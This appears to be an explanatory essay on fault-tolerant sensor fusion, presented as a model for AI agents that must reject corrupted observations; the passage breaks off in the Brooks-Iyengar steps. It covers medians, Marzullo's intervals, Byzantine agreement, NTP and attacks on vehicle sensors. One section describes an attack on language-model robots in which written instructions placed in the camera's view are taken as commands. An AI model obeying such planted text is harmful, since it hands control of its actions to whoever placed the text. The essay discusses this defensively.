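# Fault-tolerant sensor fusion as a model for agents that reject corrupted observations

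## Corrupted observations and what a guarantee against them assumes

Sensor fusion combines readings from several instruments into one estimate of what they measure. Aircraft, chemical plants and driverless cars depend on it, partly because averaging many imperfect readings gives a better one, and partly because any single instrument can break. Fault-tolerant sensor fusion combines the readings so that a limited number of broken or compromised instruments cannot pull the estimate far from the truth, and several of its methods have mathematical proofs of this.

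Five thermometers hang in a room whose true temperature is 20.0 °C. Four read 19.8, 19.9, 20.1 and 20.2, and the fifth is stuck at 85. The mean of the five readings is 33.0, which is thirteen degrees too high and matches none of the readings. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 20.1.

If the fifth thermometer jams at 850 instead, the mean rises to 186 and the median stays at 20.1. Changing one of n readings by an amount d moves the mean by d/n, so a single reading can put the mean anywhere. The median depends only on the value in the middle, so raising the largest reading further does not change it (*M-estimates and robust location estimates*, MIT lecture notes, 2003). Statisticians express this difference as a breakdown point, roughly the largest fraction of the data that can take arbitrary values without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. The textbook chapter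 *Robust estimators* gives a breakdown point of 0 for the mean. For the median it gives half of n, rounded down, divided by n, which is two in five for five thermometers. With two thermometers at 85, the median is the highest of the three working readings, 20.1 or 20.2 depending on which thermometer jammed. With three at 85, it is 85.

The median protects against corrupted readings, but the mean is usually more accurate when all five thermometers work and their errors follow a bell curve.

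### Noise, corruption and surprising truths

A source is anything that reports on the world, such as a thermometer, a radar, a program that labels camera images, a document, or another computer. Even a working source makes small errors, which engineers call noise. Deciding when an error is more than noise requires a specification. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, calls a sensor faulty when it violates its specification. His example is a thermometer with an accuracy of ε degrees and a delay of at most δ seconds. The value the computer receives must lie within ε/2 of the temperature at some moment in the last δ seconds. A thermometer that reports the temperature from an hour ago can therefore be faulty, even if that reading is correct to the hundredth of a degree.

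A corrupted observation is a report whose error exceeds what the source's specification allows. The cause may be an accident or an attack. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses the word fault for both, and divides faults into malicious ones, which somebody introduces to do harm, and nonmalicious ones such as wear, mistakes and bad design decisions. The division matters because an attacker chooses the value. A jammed thermometer that shows 85 is easy to notice, but an attacker who wanted the heating off would more likely choose a plausible reading such as 22.

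A true report can also look absurd. In September 1922 an observer at El Azizia in Libya logged 58 °C, which stood as the world's highest recorded temperature for ninety years. ASU News' *World's hottest temperature cools a bit* (2012) reports that a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) panel then rejected it. The observer was probably new to the job and had an obsolete thermometer, on which reading the wrong end of the pointer could give an error of 7 °C, large enough to count as corruption. The value also failed to match nearby stations or later readings at the same site. In 2016 a station at Mitribah in Kuwait recorded 54.0 °C, which was also extreme. The WMO asked for an independent calibration of the instrument and, according to ASU News' *WMO verifies third and fourth hottest temperatures recorded on Earth* (2019), accepted the reading as 53.9 °C ± 0.1 °C, a correction small enough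 to count as noise.

Disagreement with neighbouring stations was a good reason to doubt the El Azizia reading, but it is not a reliable test. In October 1983 a satellite returned many ozone readings over Antarctica so low that quality control flagged them. According to the climate-science blog RealClimate (2017), the scientists in charge first suspected the sensor. The only Antarctic ground data publicly available at the time, from the South Pole, showed about 300 Dobson units (the usual measure of the ozone overhead), which cast doubt on the satellite. But the depletion was real, and the satellite had detected the Antarctic ozone hole.

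Whether a report is corrupted depends on how it compares with the truth, but a fusion algorithm receives only the reports. The WMO could get outside evidence by sending an instrument to a laboratory. An algorithm has to rely on assumptions instead, beginning with one about how sources fail.

### How badly a source can fail

Marzullo ranks three classes of failure from mild to severe. The mildest is the fail-stop failure, which the rest of the system can detect. For example, if a thermometer's display goes blank, the software ignores it and uses the others.

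The next class is arbitrary failures with bounded inaccuracy. Each sensor returns an interval, such as 19.6 to 20.4, that should contain the true value. A failed sensor may return an interval in the wrong place, such as 84.6 to 85.4, but the software discards any interval wider than a known maximum. This limit matters because an interval can contain the true value and still be too wide to use, as −100 to 200 would be for controlling a room's heating. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1991) therefore counts an overlarge region as a failure, as well as a region that misses the true value.

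The most severe class has no restriction on position or width. If several computers read the same sensor, a faulty sensor can also give different values to different readers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) described this behaviour through a story of generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send contradictory messages, and a fault with no restriction on behaviour has been called a Byzantine fault ever since. Such a fault can occur without any malice. For example, a faulty device can put a marginal voltage on a shared wire, which some processors will read as 0 and others as 1. Marzullo's scheme has a single reader and does not cover this case.

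*On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) analyses how a faulty unit affects a plain average when it sends different values to different units. If N units exchange readings and each computes the mean, the means of two honest units differ by the gap between the values the faulty unit sent them, divided by N. Nothing limits that gap. If one of the five thermometers sends 20 to one heating controller and 520 to another, the controllers' averages lie 100 degrees apart, although all their other readings are the same. Ao and colleagues call the greatest disagreement among honest units precision, and the distance from the truth accuracy. Units can agree closely and still be far from the truth. As Lamport and colleagues note, a protocol that makes all processors use the same input does not make that input meaningful, and a missile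 defence system needs several radars as well as several computers.

A designer who assumes only mild failures can use fewer sources and messages. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to tolerate arbitrary faults can be reduced only by assuming something about the type of failure, and that such an assumption is unjustified where extreme reliability is needed.

### When the quantity moves

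The temperature in the example stood still. Most quantities worth measuring change between one reading and the next, and engineers commonly describe the change with a linear state model. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at time t, and the model has two lines:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t)

The matrix A maps the current state to the next one, and w is the disturbance that A does not include. Each measurement in y is a weighted sum of the state's components, with weights given by the matrix C, plus measurement noise v.

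The state of a car on a straight road is its position and speed. If the car is at 100 metres and moving at 10 metres per second, A gives 110 metres and 10 metres per second one second later, and w stands for gusts, slopes and small movements of the pedal. A satellite receiver measures the position and a wheel sensor the speed. A receiver reading of 111 metres at that point is noise, but a reading of 160 means something is wrong. An extra term a(t) represents the corruption in y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t) + a(t), where the entry of a(t) is zero for each uncorrupted source and may be any number for a corrupted one.

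The model lets a system check sources that measure different things against one another. For example, two positions taken a second apart imply a speed, which should match the wheel sensor's reading. The model also lets the system compare each reading with a prediction, as the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for this model, does at every step. But the prediction is based on earlier readings, so a corrupted reading from a minute ago may still distort the prediction used to test the next one.

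### The general form of a guarantee

Under most fusion guarantees, the output lies within a stated distance of the truth whatever the corrupted sources report, provided certain assumptions hold. In the example of the five thermometers, suppose that every working thermometer is within 0.5 degrees of the true temperature and that at most two of the five are corrupted. Then the median is also within 0.5 degrees of the truth, whatever the corrupted thermometers show. If the median were more than 0.5 degrees too high, the two readings above it would be too, so three thermometers would have an error that only a corrupted one can have. That contradicts the assumption that at most two are corrupted. The same argument rules out a median that is too low.

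The faulty thermometers also don't have to be identified. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, gives an example with four sensors, at most one of them faulty, in which two of the intervals do not overlap. One of those two must be wrong, but the readings give no basis for choosing between them, so the safe output is an interval wide enough to cover both possibilities. Marzullo's algorithm does for intervals roughly what the median does for single numbers. Rushby used a mechanical proof checker to prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that the output interval always contains the true value. Its two axioms are that a nonfaulty sensor's interval contains the actual value and that the number of faulty sensors does not exceed a given limit. The proof also assumes that all the sensors measure the same thing, because its notation uses a single constant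 for the actual value.

If a premise is false, the theorem no longer applies, but the output looks the same as before, so it helps to state the premises explicitly. Here n is the number of sources and f is the maximum number that may be corrupted at once. The main methods rely on five assumptions between them, though not every method needs all five.

1. *Common quantity.* The sources report on the same thing, or on things that a known model links. Marzullo mentions that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer by way of the gas law, and that an old reading remains usable if one knows how fast the temperature can change, at the cost of an interval that widens with age. The assumption fails in a house with three thermometers in the kitchen and two in the cellar. All five are accurate, and the median is the temperature of the kitchen.

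2. *Error bound.* An uncorrupted source errs by no more than a stated amount, or its errors follow a stated probability distribution. A distribution is the more usual choice and the stronger claim. Chew and Marzullo avoid it because it may be too strong, and Ao and colleagues point out that echoes, shadowing and obstacles often spoil the statistical models. For an everyday failure, put a bathroom scale that is good to half a kilogram on a hard floor onto a thick carpet. No part of it has broken, but the half kilogram no longer means anything.

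3. *Fault bound.* At most f of the n sources are corrupted at once. Five thermometers in a damp shed, which nobody ever inspects, will break this bound in time, and the median makes matters worse in one respect: it hides the first two failures so well that the third comes without warning. "At once" also needs care. Marzullo considers sensors that fail and then recover, so that a program which polls them in turn might catch each one at its bad moment. He requires some period during which no more than f different sensors fail at all, and has the program collect all its readings within that period.

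4. *Failure independence.* No single cause corrupts many sources together. The argument for the median above never uses this assumption. It enters earlier, as the usual reason for believing the fault bound. If each thermometer is broken with a probability of one in a hundred, independently of the rest, three or more of the five are broken about once in 100,000 cases. Add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that ruins all five and the risk grows a hundredfold. Avižienis and colleagues give a burst of electromagnetic radiation as such an event. At home, a power cut resets every mains clock to midnight, and the clocks then agree with one another perfectly.

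5. *Sound reference.* The prediction or model against which a system tests a reading has not itself been corrupted. Marzullo's worked example, a controller for a train, estimates the train's position from its starting point and the commands sent to it, and uses the estimate to catch faulty track sensors. He states the condition openly: if that estimate is wrong, then either the control program is faulty or somebody has misdescribed the train's environment. A traveller whose watch is still on home time has the same problem, and will find every correct clock in the airport wrong.

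### Why the model tempts builders of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that reads its surroundings and acts on what it reads, often without being able to verify it directly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on such models, lists text in the scene, web pages and other retrieved documents, long-term memory and messages from other agents among the inputs that can influence what a robot does. An agent could take a vote or a median over documents or other agents, as engineers do over sensors. Whether the engineers' proofs would still apply depends on which of the five assumptions still hold.

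Some of the difficulty already appears in an attack on robots that Liu and colleagues describe, in which somebody places written instructions where the robot's camera will pick them up. The vision system reads the words correctly, but the language model mistakes them for a command. The camera has not exceeded any error bound, since the words really are on the wall. Robots also differ from simple sensors such as thermometers, whose errors do not ordinarily change what they measure. Liu and colleagues stress that a robot's actions change what it observes next, so a small error at one step can grow over a long task.

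## Interval intersection and the limits of its proof

The median in the thermometer example treats readings from laboratory and cheap instruments alike. Marzullo's algorithm works on intervals instead, so a precise source can narrow the answer more than a crude one. Marzullo uses the term "abstract sensor" for a source that returns an interval. A program builds the interval from the physical device's accuracy, its reading and the reading's age. If a thermometer is accurate to ε/2 degrees and the temperature cannot change faster than Δ degrees per second, a reading T that is at most s seconds old gives the interval from T − ε/2 − Δs to T + ε/2 + Δs. The abstract sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value and is no wider than a set limit.

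A control program has to treat an interval differently from a number. Marzullo's example is a reaction vessel with a relief valve that must open when the pressure exceeds a maximum. If the maximum is 100 and the interval runs from 98 to 103, the pressure may or may not be too high. Marzullo would open the valve if any point of the interval exceeds the maximum, even though it will sometimes open needlessly. For a catalyst that should enter the vessel only above a minimum pressure, he would require every point to exceed the minimum. A wide interval can therefore open the valve when the pressure is safe or keep the catalyst out when the pressure is high enough, so a fused interval should be narrow as well as contain the true pressure.

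### Counting overlaps

Suppose four sensors measure one temperature and at most one is wrong, so n = 4 and f = 1. They return A = [9, 12], B = [10, 13], C = [11, 14] and D = [15, 18]. Marzullo's output runs from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least n − f of the intervals, here three. The points from 11 to 12 lie in A, B and C, and no other point lies in three intervals, so the output is [11, 12].

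To find it, a program sorts all the endpoints into one list and walks up the list with a counter, adding one at each lower end and subtracting one at each upper end. When a lower end and an upper end coincide, it takes the lower end first, so that intervals that only touch count as overlapping. The first value at which the counter reaches n − f is the lower end of the output. In the example, the counter is 1, 2 and 3 after the values 9, 10 and 11. A second walk from the top, with the signs reversed, gives the upper end. The counter is 1 at 18, 0 at 15, and then 1, 2 and 3 at 14, 13 and 12. The sorting takes time proportional to n log n and the walks take time proportional to n, so the method is fast even for hundreds of sensors. Researchers still build on it. *CRSF* (2026), a scheme for fusing readings while keeping them private, includes tests of five Marzullo-style algorithms on between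 3 and 261 sensors.

At least n − f sensors are correct, and every correct interval contains the true value, so the true value lies in at least n − f intervals. The output stretches from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least n − f intervals, so it contains the true value and the method is sound. No narrower interval would be safe, because any point in at least n − f intervals might be the true value.

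Rushby notes that Marzullo's paper does not explicitly state this result or that the output always exists. Rushby's machine-checked proof covers both. For the lower end, he takes the largest of the sensors' lower ends that does not exceed the truth. Every interval that contains the truth starts at or below this point and ends at or above the truth, so it contains this point too. The point therefore lies in at least n − f intervals, and the walk up the list must stop there or earlier. Rushby quotes the results about width from Marzullo without checking them by machine.

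### How wide the output can be

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true value. Marzullo's two main theorems limit the width of the output interval, and he proved both by counting.

Let l and h be the ends of the output. Each lies in at least n − f of the n intervals. Any two sets of n − f intervals share at least n − 2f, so at least n − 2f intervals contain both l and h, and everything in between. The output cannot be wider than any of those intervals.

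At least n − 2f of the sensors' intervals contain the whole output. If f is less than half of n, then n − 2f is at least 1, so the output is no wider than some sensor's interval, though that sensor may be faulty. If f is less than a third of n, then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of the intervals containing the output comes from a correct sensor. The output is then no wider than that sensor's interval, whatever the faulty sensors return. Tolerating one fault in this stronger sense takes at least four sensors.

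The difference shows if D fails by returning a uselessly wide interval, [−100, 100]. The points in at least three of the four intervals then run from 10 to 13, so the output has width 3, the same as each correct sensor's interval. Without B, the output covers the points in at least two of the three remaining intervals. These run from 9 to 14, a wider range than either A or C. Three sensors are enough for a useful bound only if the software can recognise and discard intervals that are too wide.

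A fourth sensor also improves accuracy when no sensor is faulty. Marzullo shows that when n = 2f + 1 and no sensor is detectably faulty, the output cannot be narrower than the narrowest sensor interval. With A, B and C and f = 1, the output is [10, 13], as wide as each sensor's interval. Adding a correct fourth sensor that returns [8.5, 11.5] narrows the output to [10, 12].

If half or more of the sensors may be faulty, the output interval can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose A and B are correct, the other two sensors both return [100, 103], and the designer has allowed for two faults. The output is [10, 103], which contains the true value but is too wide for a controller to use.

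The bound also weakens when each sensor reports several quantities, such as a position in three dimensions. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee's *Resilient Multidimensional Sensor Fusion Using Measurement History* replaces the intervals with polyhedra (flat-sided regions). Its algorithm intersects every group of n − f polyhedra and outputs the smallest convex region that covers all the intersections. The soundness proof carries over unchanged, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. The output is certain to be no larger than some sensor's region only if f is less than n divided by the number of the output's corners. An interval has two corners, which gives the earlier condition that fewer than half the sensors are faulty. If the output is a square and f is one, four sensors are too few for this bound. For example, if each sensor returns a triangle that covers half of the same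 square and leaves out a different corner, every corner lies in three triangles and the output is the whole square.

### A small movement and a large jump

If D slides left from [15, 18] in the original example, the output does not change until D's lower end reaches 13. The point 13 then lies in B, C and D, so it might be the true value, and the output jumps from [11, 12] to [11, 13]. The points between 12 and 13 lie in only two intervals, so they cannot be the true value. Marzullo includes them so that the control program always receives a single interval.

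| D | Marzullo's output | Schmid and Schossmaier's output |
|---|---|---|
| [15, 18] | [11, 12] | [11, 13] |
| [13.01, 16.01] | [11, 12] | [11, 13] |
| [13, 16] | [11, 13] | [11, 13] |

A controller that uses the midpoint would register a temperature rise from 11.5 to 12 because one sensor's reading moved by a hundredth of a degree. If D's reading fluctuates around 13, the midpoint moves back and forth by half a degree. Rushby warns that such a change could send a "thump" through the control laws to the actuators (the motors and valves that act on the plant) and make the plant less safe. Computers that fuse slightly different copies of the readings can also produce quite different outputs.

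Leslie Lamport, who co-wrote the Byzantine generals paper, raised this objection in the 1980s while working on clocks. He asked for a rule that satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that small changes in the inputs produce correspondingly small changes in the output. His own averaging rule ignored the widths of the intervals, and he knew of no simple rule that did better. Schmid and Schossmaier (2001) supplied one in *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition*. The lower end of their output is the (f+1)th largest of the lower ends, and the upper end is the (f+1)th smallest of the upper ends. In the example, f + 1 is 2. The second largest of the lower ends (9, 10, 11 and 15) is 11, and the second smallest of the upper ends (12, 13, 14 and 18) is 13. The output is [11, 13] both before and after the slide.

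The rule is sound because only a faulty sensor can have a lower end above the true value. At most f sensors are faulty, so the (f+1)th largest lower end cannot be above the true value, and the same reasoning applies to the upper ends. The rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition because if every lower end moves by less than δ, the (f+1)th largest also moves by less than δ. Marzullo's paper contains the same formula as a shortcut for when all the intervals overlap one another, and Schmid and Schossmaier apply it in every case.

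Schmid and Schossmaier also prove that their rule is optimal, in that any sound rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition must return an interval that contains theirs. The extra width over Marzullo's interval is therefore the minimum needed to satisfy that condition. The two rules have the same worst case, and they agree whenever no sensor's interval is disjoint from Marzullo's output. But this result concerns intervals, and a controller often needs a single number. Schmid and Schossmaier point out that the midpoint of Marzullo's interval has the smallest worst-case error, and that Lamport's cruder average can sometimes be closer to the truth than the midpoint of their own interval. Brooks and Iyengar's 1996 variant relaxes the worst-case guarantee to get a more precise estimate.

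### Faults that diagnosis misses

An interval that has no point in common with Marzullo's output cannot contain the truth, so the sensor behind it must be faulty. In the original example, this test identifies D as faulty. The program can then drop D and reduce both n and f by one, which lowers the proportion of faults it has to allow for. Because D is so clearly wrong, including it also narrows the output. With A, B and C alone and one fault possible, the output was [10, 13]. With D included, D accounts for the only permitted fault, so the truth must lie in all three of the other intervals.

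The test works less well after D has moved to [13, 16]. A and D do not overlap, so one of them is faulty, but the test flags neither because both touch the output [11, 13]. The test misses any faulty interval that overlaps the output, so small faults are the most likely to go undetected.

Diagnosis also conflicts with the smoother rule. Schmid and Schossmaier advise removing faulty intervals first, because that can only tighten the result. If the program drops D at [15, 18] and then applies their rule to A, B and C with f = 0, it gets [11, 12]. When D reaches 13, the program can no longer reject it and the output becomes [11, 13], so the test that decides which sensors to keep has reintroduced the jump.

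### An attacker who sees the other readings

Unlike an ordinary fault, an attacker who controls a sensor can choose errors that escape detection. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, study this case for vehicles whose sensors share a communication line, or bus. Each sensor sends its interval in a fixed time slot, and every device on the bus can read every message, so a sensor in a late slot can read the earlier intervals before it sends its own.

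The attacker cannot push the truth out of the output if he controls at most f sensors, because the soundness proof holds whatever those sensors report. He can only make the output wider. That is still harmful, because the system raises an alarm if any point of the output is an unsafe value, and constant false alarms can stop a vehicle from doing its work. To avoid detection, he must report an interval that overlaps the output. The system knows how wide each sensor's interval should be, so he can choose only the interval's position.

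Suppose the attacker controls D, which has width 3, and sends last. He has seen A, B and C, so his best choice is [10, 13], a copy of B. The output becomes [10, 13], three times as wide as the intersection of the three honest intervals, and D looks like a good sensor. If D sends first, he knows only what D measured. The true value might be anywhere in that interval, so he has to include the whole interval to be certain of overlapping the output. Since the interval he sends is no wider than the honest one, he can only send the honest reading.

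The effect of an attack also depends on which sensors the attacker controls. Ivanov and colleagues prove that corrupting the sensors with the widest intervals does not increase the greatest possible width of the output, because an uncorrupted wide interval could have landed in the same position. Corrupting those with the narrowest intervals can produce the worst case for that number of attacked sensors. A corrupted precise sensor can place its interval at one end of the wide intervals while the true value is at the other, whereas an uncorrupted one would have confined the true value to a narrow range. They recommend that designers protect the most precise sensors first.

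Ivanov and colleagues also recommend that sensors transmit in order from most to least precise. An attacker who controls one of the most precise sensors, which are the most worth attacking, then has to send its reading after seeing few of the others, and only the wide sensors send after most readings are visible. This order is not better in every case, so they averaged over the possible readings in simulated systems of three to five sensors, with each sensor equally likely to be under attack. For three sensors of widths 5, 11 and 17, one of them attacked, the average output was 10.77 wide with the most precise first and 13.58 with the least precise first. For five sensors, four of width 5 and one of width 20, the averages were 6.71 and 10.32 when two were attacked, but almost equal, 6.13 and 6.15, when only one was. The recommended order never gave a larger average in any system they tried,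 though they say this does not establish the result for every possible system.

Sensor order affected false alarms in a simulation of three military robots driving in a line. Each robot had two wheel encoders, a satellite receiver and a camera, with intervals 0.2, 1 and 2 mph wide respectively. The target speed was 10 mph, and an alarm sounded if the output reached 9.5 or 10.5 mph. With the least precise sensor first, the output wrongly reached the upper limit in 15.29% of runs and the lower limit in 16.8%. In random order the figures were 5.22% and 5.61%, and with the most precise sensor first there were no false alarms. On a real robot with three sensors and an attacked encoder in the middle slot, putting the most precise sensor first reduced the average width from 0.652 to 0.399 metres per second.

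A sensor that the designer knows is hard to attack should send last, regardless of its precision, so that no attacker sees its reading in time to use it. The first version of the work, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee's *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, gives the example of an inertial unit, which measures motion from inside the vehicle and is much harder to deceive than a satellite receiver.

Past readings can reduce the width further. The program carries each sensor's previous interval forward with a model of the vehicle's motion, widens it to allow for disturbances, and intersects it with the same sensor's new interval. This never widens the output. In the robot simulation, it cut false alarms with the worst order to 2.98% and 2.63%. But it requires stronger assumptions: disturbances must stay within the model's limit, and a sensor counts as correct only if it has been right in every round. For sensors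 that fail briefly and recover, Ivanov and colleagues offer a weaker method, which fuses each round separately and then combines the results.

### Clocks on the internet

The best-known descendant of the algorithm is in the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks from servers on the internet. The University of Delaware's *Clock Select Algorithm* traces it to Marzullo's doctoral dissertation. A computer asks several servers for the time and estimates how far its own clock is from each of theirs. It does not know how the round-trip delay divides between the outward and return journeys, so each estimate may be wrong by up to half the delay. That amount, plus an allowance for other errors that build up, gives an interval around the estimate. This error bound is unusually good because it rests mostly on a delay that the computer measures itself.

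The value of f is not known in advance, so the computer starts with f = 0, looks for an interval that lies in m − f of the servers' intervals, and raises f by one each time it fails. It gives up when f reaches half of m. For the original four intervals, it would fail at f = 0, find [11, 12] at f = 1, and reject D as a "falseticker".

Choosing f in this way gives up part of Marzullo's guarantee. Suppose the truth is 11.2 and D is slightly wrong, at [11.8, 14.8]. All four intervals overlap from 11.8 to 12, so the search succeeds at f = 0 with an interval that does not contain the truth. With f fixed at 1, Marzullo's algorithm returns [11, 13], which does. NTP computes the time by taking the midpoints of the surviving intervals, removing outliers and averaging the rest, so D's midpoint of 13.3 is among the candidates. *NTPv4 Specification* (Mills, 2010) sets a stricter condition, that the number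 of midpoints outside the interval must equal f. Under that condition the computer would find no acceptable majority among these four servers and would not adjust its clock.

Mills writes that these algorithms have coped well with accidental server faults but were "not necessarily designed to defeat determined intruders". *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues, 2024) points out that encryption does not stop such attackers, because an attacker on the network can shift a clock just by delaying packets. NTP typically relies on about four servers, and even with hundreds it is no longer protected once half the samples are compromised. The paper proposes Khronos, which runs alongside NTP as a check. Khronos draws perhaps 15 servers at random from a pool of 500, discards the lowest and highest thirds of their answers, and averages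 the rest if they agree closely enough. By the paper's analysis, an attacker who controls a seventh of the pool would need more than 20 years, on average, to shift a clock by 100 milliseconds.

The next version of the protocol may leave the choice of method open. The IETF draft *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2025) covers only the messages that computers exchange and leaves source selection out of scope.

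### True intervals and a true f

Marzullo's proof requires the correct sensors' intervals to contain the true value, so the designer has to make them wide enough. For the wheel encoders on the robots, Ivanov and colleagues used the manufacturer's figures for measurement error and allowed for timing errors. For the satellite receiver and the camera, they drove the robot in the open, compared each sensor with a precise tachometer, and used the largest deviation they saw. That deviation reflects only the conditions of the drive. A satellite receiver may do much worse in a tunnel, and its interval will not widen unless the designer has planned for it. A neural network that estimates speed from images has no manufacturer's figure for its error.

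Working instruments can also have intervals that are too narrow. NTP widens very small intervals to a minimum, by default one millisecond, because the intervals of excellent clocks on a fast local network can fail to overlap even when the clocks differ by an insignificant amount. Khronos uses a bound of about 25 milliseconds on the error of a good server, and Rozen-Schiff and colleagues report that about 83% of servers meet it. The other 17% count as faulty in the proof, although many may be honest, so an error bound that is too tight uses up the allowance for faults.

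The value of f is harder to check. Ivanov and colleagues set it just below half of n to be safe, which makes the output wider. For the original four intervals, f = 1 gives [11, 12], f = 2 gives [10, 13], and f = 3 gives [9, 18]. An empty output proves that f is too small, as f = 0 does here, but a non-empty output doesn't prove that f is large enough. If the true temperature is 12.5, B and C are correct and A and D are wrong. With f = 1, the program returns [11, 12], which misses the true temperature, and reports D as the only fault. With f = 2, it returns [10, 13], which contains the true temperature. The four readings are the same whichever f is used, so the designer has to choose f from knowledge of how the sensors fail.

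## How many corrupted sensors can be tolerated

If all the sources measure the same thing and one trustworthy computer combines them, 2f + 1 sources are enough to tolerate f corrupted ones. If several computers must reach the same result and some of them may be faulty, the number rises to 3f + 1. If the sensors measure different parts of a moving system, the number of corrupted sensors that can be tolerated depends on what each sensor measures as well as how many there are.

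### One trusted combiner

Suppose two thermometers show 20 °C, two show 25 °C, and up to two may be corrupted. Either pair could be the corrupted one, and the four readings would be the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them can be right in both. The same holds for any 2f sources when f may be corrupted, since the f corrupted sources can all report one false value while the other f report the true one.

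If at most f of 2f + 1 sources are corrupted, the honest ones outnumber them. If honest sources report identical values, as identical computers do when they receive the same input, the majority value is correct. If honest sources differ by small errors, the median is safe, because it always equals an honest reading or lies between two of them.

Tolerating milder failures takes fewer sources. If a failed source simply goes silent, f + 1 are enough, since any source that still reports is correct. With arbitrary failures, f + 1 sources are enough to detect a problem but not to correct it. At least one source is correct, so a false report causes a disagreement, but the computer cannot tell which value to use.

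### Several nodes that must agree

The combining computer can also fail, so designers of critical systems install several and compare their outputs. Voting on the outputs is reliable only if the working computers, or nodes, start from the same input. Lamport and colleagues point out that inputs can differ even when nothing is broken, for example when two processors read a clock just as it advances and one gets the old time and the other the new one. A faulty sensor can even send each node a different value.

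The Byzantine generals problem reduces this difficulty to the case of a single sender. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In a control system, the commander is the unit that supplies an input, and the lieutenants are the computers that read it. To share many inputs, the nodes run a procedure that solves this problem once for each input.

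Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent both orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues warn that equally plausible informal arguments have "proved" false results, and they refer to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

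The result extends to larger groups. If some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating f members of the larger group. One traitor among the three would control only f of the simulated generals, so the procedure would succeed. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, no such procedure exists, and the minimum is 3f + 1 generals.

Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his value to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays the value he received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the commander's true value at least twice. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they reach the same result. If the values are numbers, the lieutenants can take the median instead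 of the majority.

With more traitors, each lieutenant passes on his value by acting as commander in a smaller version of the same procedure. This takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. The last round alone requires up to 6 messages for four generals with one traitor, 120 for seven with two, and 3,024 for ten with three.

The procedure also requires that every message arrive unaltered and that the receiver can identify the sender and detect missing messages. In practice, detecting missing messages requires time limits and roughly synchronised clocks. A broken line between two computers counts as the failure of one of them.

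Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement, and Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can then be solved for any number of traitors. Lieutenant 2 cannot invent a signed order to retreat, and if the commander signs two contradictory orders, they reveal him as a traitor. But a signature proves only who sent a reading. A broken thermometer can sign a false temperature, so the system still needs 2f + 1 thermometers to tolerate f broken ones.

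### Settling for approximate agreement

The generals' problem is no easier if they only need to agree approximately, as two heating controllers might on a temperature. If three generals could agree on an attack time to within ten minutes, they could solve the original problem by using one o'clock to mean attack and two o'clock to mean retreat.

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, study nodes that each start with their own value. The nodes' outputs must lie within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of the honest starting values. In each round, every node sends its value to all the others, discards the f highest and f lowest values it receives, and averages a selection of the rest.

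Suppose three honest nodes hold 10, 11 and 12, and a faulty fourth sends 0 to one node and 20 to another. The node that receives 0 discards its lowest and highest values, 0 and 12, and averages 10 and 11 to get 10.5. The node that receives 20 discards 10 and 20, and gets 11.5. The largest gap between honest nodes has fallen from 2 to 1. Each further round at least halves the gap, so eight rounds bring the honest nodes within 0.01 of one another. With seven nodes, one of them faulty, the gap shrinks at least fivefold in each round.

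With three nodes, one of them faulty, the honest nodes may never converge. If they hold 10 and 12, the faulty node can send 0 to the first and 20 to the second. After discarding the highest and lowest values, the first still has 10 and the second still has 12, and this can continue forever. So 2f + 1 nodes are enough to keep each output within the honest range, but not to make the outputs converge. Convergence requires the shortened lists of any two honest nodes to share a value. Their original lists differ in at most f places, and n − 2f values remain after the discarding, so n − 2f must be greater than f. This again gives a minimum of 3f + 1 nodes.

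Approximate agreement helps most when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A node then cannot tell a slow node from a dead one, and no procedure that always finishes can guarantee exact agreement, even with a single fault. Dolev and colleagues show that approximate agreement is still possible, although their procedure needs more than 5f nodes to tolerate f faulty ones.

### The Brooks-Iyengar algorithm

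The algorithm of Brooks and Iyengar (1996), in *Robust distributed computing and sensing algorithm*, applies a similar idea to intervals. It produces a single number as well as an interval, which suits a controller that needs one value to act on. The following are the steps for each node, as Ao and colleagues describe them:

1. Collect an interval from every source.
2. Divide the line into regions at the ends of the intervals, and count how many intervals cover each region. This count is the region's weight.
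3. Discard every region with a weight below n − f.
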